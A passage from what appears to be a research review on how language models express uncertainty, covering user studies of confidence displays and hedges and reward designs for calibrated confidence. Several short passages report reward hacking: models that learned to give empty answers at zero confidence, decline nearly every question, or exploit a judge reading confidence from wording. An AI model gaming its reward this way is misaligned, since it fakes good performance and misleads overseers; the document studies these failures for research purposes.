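Shading raised people's rate of agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so accuracy didn't improve. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. Some participants said it guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

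The diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but they checked its answers less. They searched the web on 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and opened fewer links, though the paper's inconsistent figures leave the size of that second drop unclear. The researchers worry that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Some of the drop in searches may have been sensible, because people with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong but only 16% of those it got right. The group that saw no uncertainty showed no significant difference between the two.

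The single score and the diagram both made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or people's confidence in the AI.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the displays also used different measurements. The bar and the diagram relied on stated confidence, while the shading came from token probabilities. The researchers also balanced the questions by correctness and by level of uncertainty, which may have made the scores no more uncertain for wrong answers than for right ones. If so, no display could have helped people find the errors. The study is therefore stronger evidence that displays change behavior than it is that accurate displays can't improve decisions.

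### Telling readers what to check

Shading also leaves readers to work out what is doubtful and what to do about it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of language models to mark anything that seemed uncertain in long answers. The users marked whole passages and contradictions between sentences as well as single words. One noticed an answer in which an object was observed in 1054 but, in a later sentence, first detected in 1968. Word shading could miss this contradiction because each year might be highly probable in its own sentence.

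U-Lens collects doubtful material into a list of things to check, puts the most important first, and gives each an explanation and possible responses. In a test with 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking, U-Lens made their checking more efficient than a display of confidence cues did, and it reduced their workload. The test was small, but it suggests that readers need help choosing what to check as well as noticing doubt.

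### When a hedge helps

A hedge in the answer needs no special display, but its effect depends on the phrasing. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of expressing doubt. According to a summary by Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty was less effective.

Strong hedges can lead people to disregard nearly every answer that contains them. In the user study in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "It's most likely" 84% and "I am certain it's" 96%. "I'm not sure" was also the most common hedge the chat models in that study produced.

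Suppose a model attaches "I'm not sure, maybe it's" to 100 answers, of which 60 are right. A reader who relies on 4% of the 100 answers avoids about 38 wrong ones but gives up about 58 right ones. If the reader looks up the rest, the reader loses only time. If the reader ignores those answers instead, the hedge is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

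*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured how hedging affects an AI's influence on people's beliefs. In the study, 304 people rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. On average, hedged responses moved people 10.6 points toward the AI's position, compared with 15.6 for plain responses and 13.2 for strongly worded ones. People moved away from the AI's position after 23% of the hedged responses and 18% of the plain ones. The AI was always right about the factual claims, so any hedge that weakened its influence on those ratings kept people further from the truth.

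Showing uncertainty seems to improve people's beliefs when the signal tracks errors, and otherwise it tends to lower trust in right and wrong answers alike. Wu and colleagues added hedges regardless of how sure the model was, and a hedge on a right answer can only reduce justified trust, so their results don't mean that models should avoid hedging. Steyvers and colleagues' matched responses are a better guide to what informative hedges could do, and with those, readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence that showing uncertainty improves decisions is weaker, since neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Villavicencio and colleagues found a gain in accuracy.

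### Advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

An AI answer can also override doubts that the reader already had. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

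In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a later experiment, where the AI's advice appeared automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

In the experiment that measured both confidence and accuracy, people were more confident but less accurate when AI was available. People with neither AI nor payment for accuracy had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right. With AI available, average confidence was 75.9 and accuracy was 10%, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

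People have less reason to decline a question when a wrong guess costs nothing, so three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. In the first experiment to remind people of these stakes before every question, they declined 41% of the questions without AI and 8% with it. Those with AI got 16% right and lost about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent. However, the payments did make people consult the AI less and answer more accurately when it was available.

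Following advice is reasonable when it is usually right, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test reliable advice or vary how certain the advice sounded. A useful next experiment would give people the same wrong answers with and without "I'm not sure" and count how often they decline to answer. It should also include right answers, to measure how often the hedge makes people decline when the advice is right.

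## Training models to report their uncertainty

Training can directly reward a model for accurately reporting its chance of being right. Capping the margin in DPO, steering activations and removing a reward model's penalty for hedging can all reduce overconfidence, but they don't teach a model to make such reports. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about a question, answer it, write a short analysis of what might be wrong with the answer and then state a confidence between 0 and 1. The model's reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and its stated confidence.

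### Why honesty pays

Let $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The stated confidence $q$ appears only in the last term, so the model does best by stating $q = p$. It then earns $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

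Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about when the bridge opened. Its average reward is 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. A right-or-wrong reward would average 0.70 whatever number the model stated, so training would not favor any number over another. Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward does depend on the stated number, but linearly, so it always favors an extreme.

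Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues continued training a model with only this penalty, it began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy and calibration error (ECE) both fell to zero.

The kind of penalty matters too. Log loss is also lowest at the true probability, but it has no upper limit. With log loss in place of the squared error, an honest report earns

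$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative when $p$ is between zero and about 65%. A sure failure with 0% confidence earns 0, so it beats an honest attempt on any question in that range. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task, where the model had to predict the next draw from five options and was allowed to decline. The version trained with log loss declined almost every time and got nothing right, while the version trained with squared error was right 34% of the time. On real questions the log-loss version didn't collapse, so the danger depends on the task.

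### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

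| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, answer's token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
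| Reward with squared error, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy. Its advantage over the right-or-wrong reward is partly unsurprising, because the model trained with that reward had never practiced stating a confidence. The classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the first model's answers, is a fairer comparison. The classifier and the trained reports did about equally well on HotpotQA, but the reports separated right from wrong answers much better on unfamiliar questions.

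After right-or-wrong training, the model's token probabilities ranked HotpotQA answers fairly well (0.72), but its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones (0.50). The probabilities therefore contained information about uncertainty that the model did not express. Training with the new reward produced stated confidence that ranked answers nearly as well as those probabilities did.

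Calibration was less reliable outside the training domain. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it got 12% of the questions right, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. If it was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% and 61% respectively, so its confidence rose much less than its accuracy. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but only because it was highly confident on every set and usually right on this one. Its AUROC there was 0.50, which is chance level, compared with 0.73 for the model trained with the new reward.

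The written analysis helped less than the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward lowered that model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A repeat with another model, OLMo-2-7B, shows that a calibrated confidence score can be nearly useless. After training with the new reward, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, down from 0.79 before any of this training, but its AUROC had risen only from 0.55 to 0.58. Its accuracy was 61%, and its Brier score was 0.24, the same as it would have gotten by stating 61% every time. On these questions, the model learned little more than its average accuracy. Its AUROC was higher on the other six sets, at 0.65.

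### Numbers the model almost never states

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, examined the confidence that three open models stated before any such training. Fewer than 5% of their responses gave a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence clustered near the top of the scale for both right and wrong answers.

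Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states the value $c_i$, $u_i$ the average reward for stating it and $J$ the average reward over all values. The strength with which training pushes the logit $\eta_i$ of that value up or down is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Training pushes a model only weakly toward a confidence value it rarely states, however much better that value would be. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 98 out of 100 responses and 40% in the other two. The push toward 40% is about 0.006. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.076, roughly 13 times as strong. In this study, training also estimates the push from only eight responses per question, and about 85% of such groups would include no response that states 40%.

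So reinforcement learning does correct rare confidence values, but very slowly. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, ECE fell during training but AUROC stayed flat, because the model mostly moved its probability among a few high numbers. In the final tests, however, average AUROC on mathematics was 0.82, up from 0.72 before training. Damani and colleagues' own model came to use the full range of confidence on HotpotQA, perhaps because it started from a base model whose stated confidence varied more. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that stated numbers cluster on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after this kind of training. It proposes replacing the written number with a readout that training can adjust directly.

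The September paper's remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which gets the model used to stating many different values. The researchers had the model answer each question 50 times and gave each response the target

$$c^* = 0.5\,s + 0.5\,z,$$

where $s$ is the share of the 50 that were right and $z$ is 1 or 0 for the response itself. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, and the average is still 0.6. Since 61% of the targets came out as exactly 0 or 1, the researchers drew equally many responses for each target value. The model learned the confidence from all of these responses, but learned the reasoning and answer only from the right ones, so that it wouldn't imitate mistakes.

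Adding this step before training with Damani and colleagues' reward lowered average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight sets of mathematics problems and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of non-mathematical questions. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on the mathematics problems and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the other questions. The step also improved both measures for four other reinforcement learning methods. Fine-tuning alone lowered AUROC on the non-mathematical questions from 0.66 to 0.61, so it doesn't replace reinforcement learning.

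### Scoring every possible number at once

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid sampling the number at all. After the model has answered, they read the probability $q_i$ that it assigns to each whole percentage from 0 to 100, and train it to minimize

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model gives 60% probability to stating a confidence of "90" and 40% to "20". The loss is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.2², or about 0.50, and moving probability from 90 to 20 reduces it. Over many answers, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right.

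Training covers every value this way, even rare ones. But the derivative of this loss contains the same factor as the formula above, so the push toward a rare value is still weak on average.

The method needed only 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one answer to each. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
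| Ministral-8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.62 → 0.69 |

Qwen's confidence scores stayed far too high, and its ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.42. But its ranking improved about as much as Llama's, so rescaling may be able to fix much of the remaining error.

Li and colleagues also asked the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty in its own words and had GPT-4o estimate the confidence those words conveyed. The estimates had an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the untrained model. This is some evidence that training a model to report numerical confidence also improves its verbal hedges, at least when the prompt asks for them.

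Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings were slightly better than GPT-4o's own (AUROC 0.63 against 0.59). Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so this training must at least partly teach a model to judge a question and an answer from the outside, which is useful but different from reporting its own uncertainty.

### Hedges matched to repeated answers

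All the methods above require knowing which answers are right. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which requires only the model and a list of questions because it matches the wording of an answer to how much the model's answers to the same question agree.

They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions, measured the share of the other samples compatible with each answer, and added a hedge that people associate with that level of agreement. For example, if six answers give 1931 for the bridge, three give 1932 and one gives 1934, each 1931 answer agrees with five of the other nine, or 56%, and gets "likely". Each 1932 answer agrees with two of the other nine and gets "unlikely". The 1934 answer agrees with none and gets "impossible". They then had another model work the hedges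 into the sentences and fine-tuned the original model on the results.

Training raised the faithfulness score of OLMo 2 (13 billion parameters) on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78, while prompting it to hedge gave only 0.58. On two other question sets, the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77, just above the 0.75 that a model could get by always sounding 50% sure. However, the trained model's hedges varied from answer to answer. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

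The wording at the bottom of the scale is oddly strong. On PopQA, 54% of the trained model's answers came with "impossible" or "almost impossible". If a model rarely repeats an answer, "I don't know" is justified, but "It is impossible that the bridge opened in 1934" is a much stronger claim, and a false one if the guess is right. A second set of hedges, including "uncertain" and "maybe", worked equally well in training, so developers could choose milder wording.

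The larger limitation is that this method does not correct confident errors. If the model gives the same false name in all ten samples, the method trains it to present that name as certain. Eikema and colleagues accept this because they think earlier training should handle correctness.

### Signaling doubt before the answer

A confidence score at the end of a response comes too late to change the answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares such a score with a special marker that the model can write at any point in its reasoning to signal that it is unsure of a fact.

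The reward was $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. This is Damani and colleagues' reward multiplied out. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score was 0.166, well below the 0.230 the model would have got by always stating its average accuracy, so in this case its stated confidence does help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a separate comparison, 69% of wrong answers still had a confidence above 50% after temperature scaling, compared with 3% after training.

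A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, it averages $7p - 2$ points without the marker and $3.5p$ with it, so it should use the marker whenever $p$ is below about 57%.

After this training, 99.9% of responses to six sets of factual questions ended with an answer in the required form, up from 58.9%. This makes the rise in overall accuracy, from 17.7% to 28.5%, misleading. If responses without such an answer counted as wrong, accuracy among the rest was about 30% before training and 29% after. The marker became more useful, appearing in 58.7% of responses with wrong answers, up from 38.0%, but about two in five wrong answers still had no warning.

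Guo and colleagues used each signal to decide when the model should search. On 2,500 questions, models that never searched got 25.9% right and models that always searched got 28.4%. The model guided by the end score got 41.6% right while searching on 48% of the questions, and the model guided by the marker got 40.9% right while searching on 61%. Some of this gain may come from better answers after training rather than better-timed searches. The score seems to be the more efficient guide to whether an answer needs checking, while the marker can prompt a search before the model has settled on a year.

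Training the model to print the score barely changed the structure of its activations, whereas training it to produce the marker reshaped the activations in the late layers. Guo and colleagues infer that the model already had a confidence signal, and that the first kind of training connected that signal to the score.

### From a good number to the reader

Even a well-trained confidence estimate can be lost before anyone reads it. In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, models were asked who won a certain oceanography award in 2018. The model trained with their reward gave a wrong name with 25% confidence and noted that the name wasn't well known in the field. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. Both put the answer and the confidence in separate fields. If an interface displays only the answer, or an agent passes only the answer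 to the next agent, the recipient gets a wrong name without a warning, whichever model produced it.

### Evidence from commercial developers

It is not publicly known whether the leading companies train their models this way. According to *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), the reward functions behind frontier reasoning models are undocumented. OpenAI has argued for penalizing wrong answers more than "I don't know", as The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports, but that proposal is about how benchmarks are scored. TypeSafe says it uses "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", but the details aren't public, according to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026).

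*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the most detailed account from a developer, describes training a model to abstain rather than to state its confidence. A judge compares each answer with a verified one and gives 1 point if it is right, 0.5 if the model abstains and 0 if it is wrong. The model should therefore answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

That threshold is fixed in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that if the harm from errors changes, such a model generally has to be retrained or replaced. If the model gave a calibrated confidence instead, a hospital could accept only answers above 95% and a quiz app those above 50%. Abstention training also teaches a model less about degrees of confidence. Damani and colleagues tried the same three rewards on HotpotQA, then made the model answer every question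 and state its confidence. Its AUROC was 0.61 and its ECE 0.31, compared with 0.69 and 0.03 for a model trained with their own reward.

The developer of Beam first tried a finer reward with five levels, which ranked plain, hedged and missing answers in the same order as OpenAI's Model Spec. It abandoned this design because the judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit that. Having the model state its confidence as a number avoids this weakness, because a formula can score the number directly.
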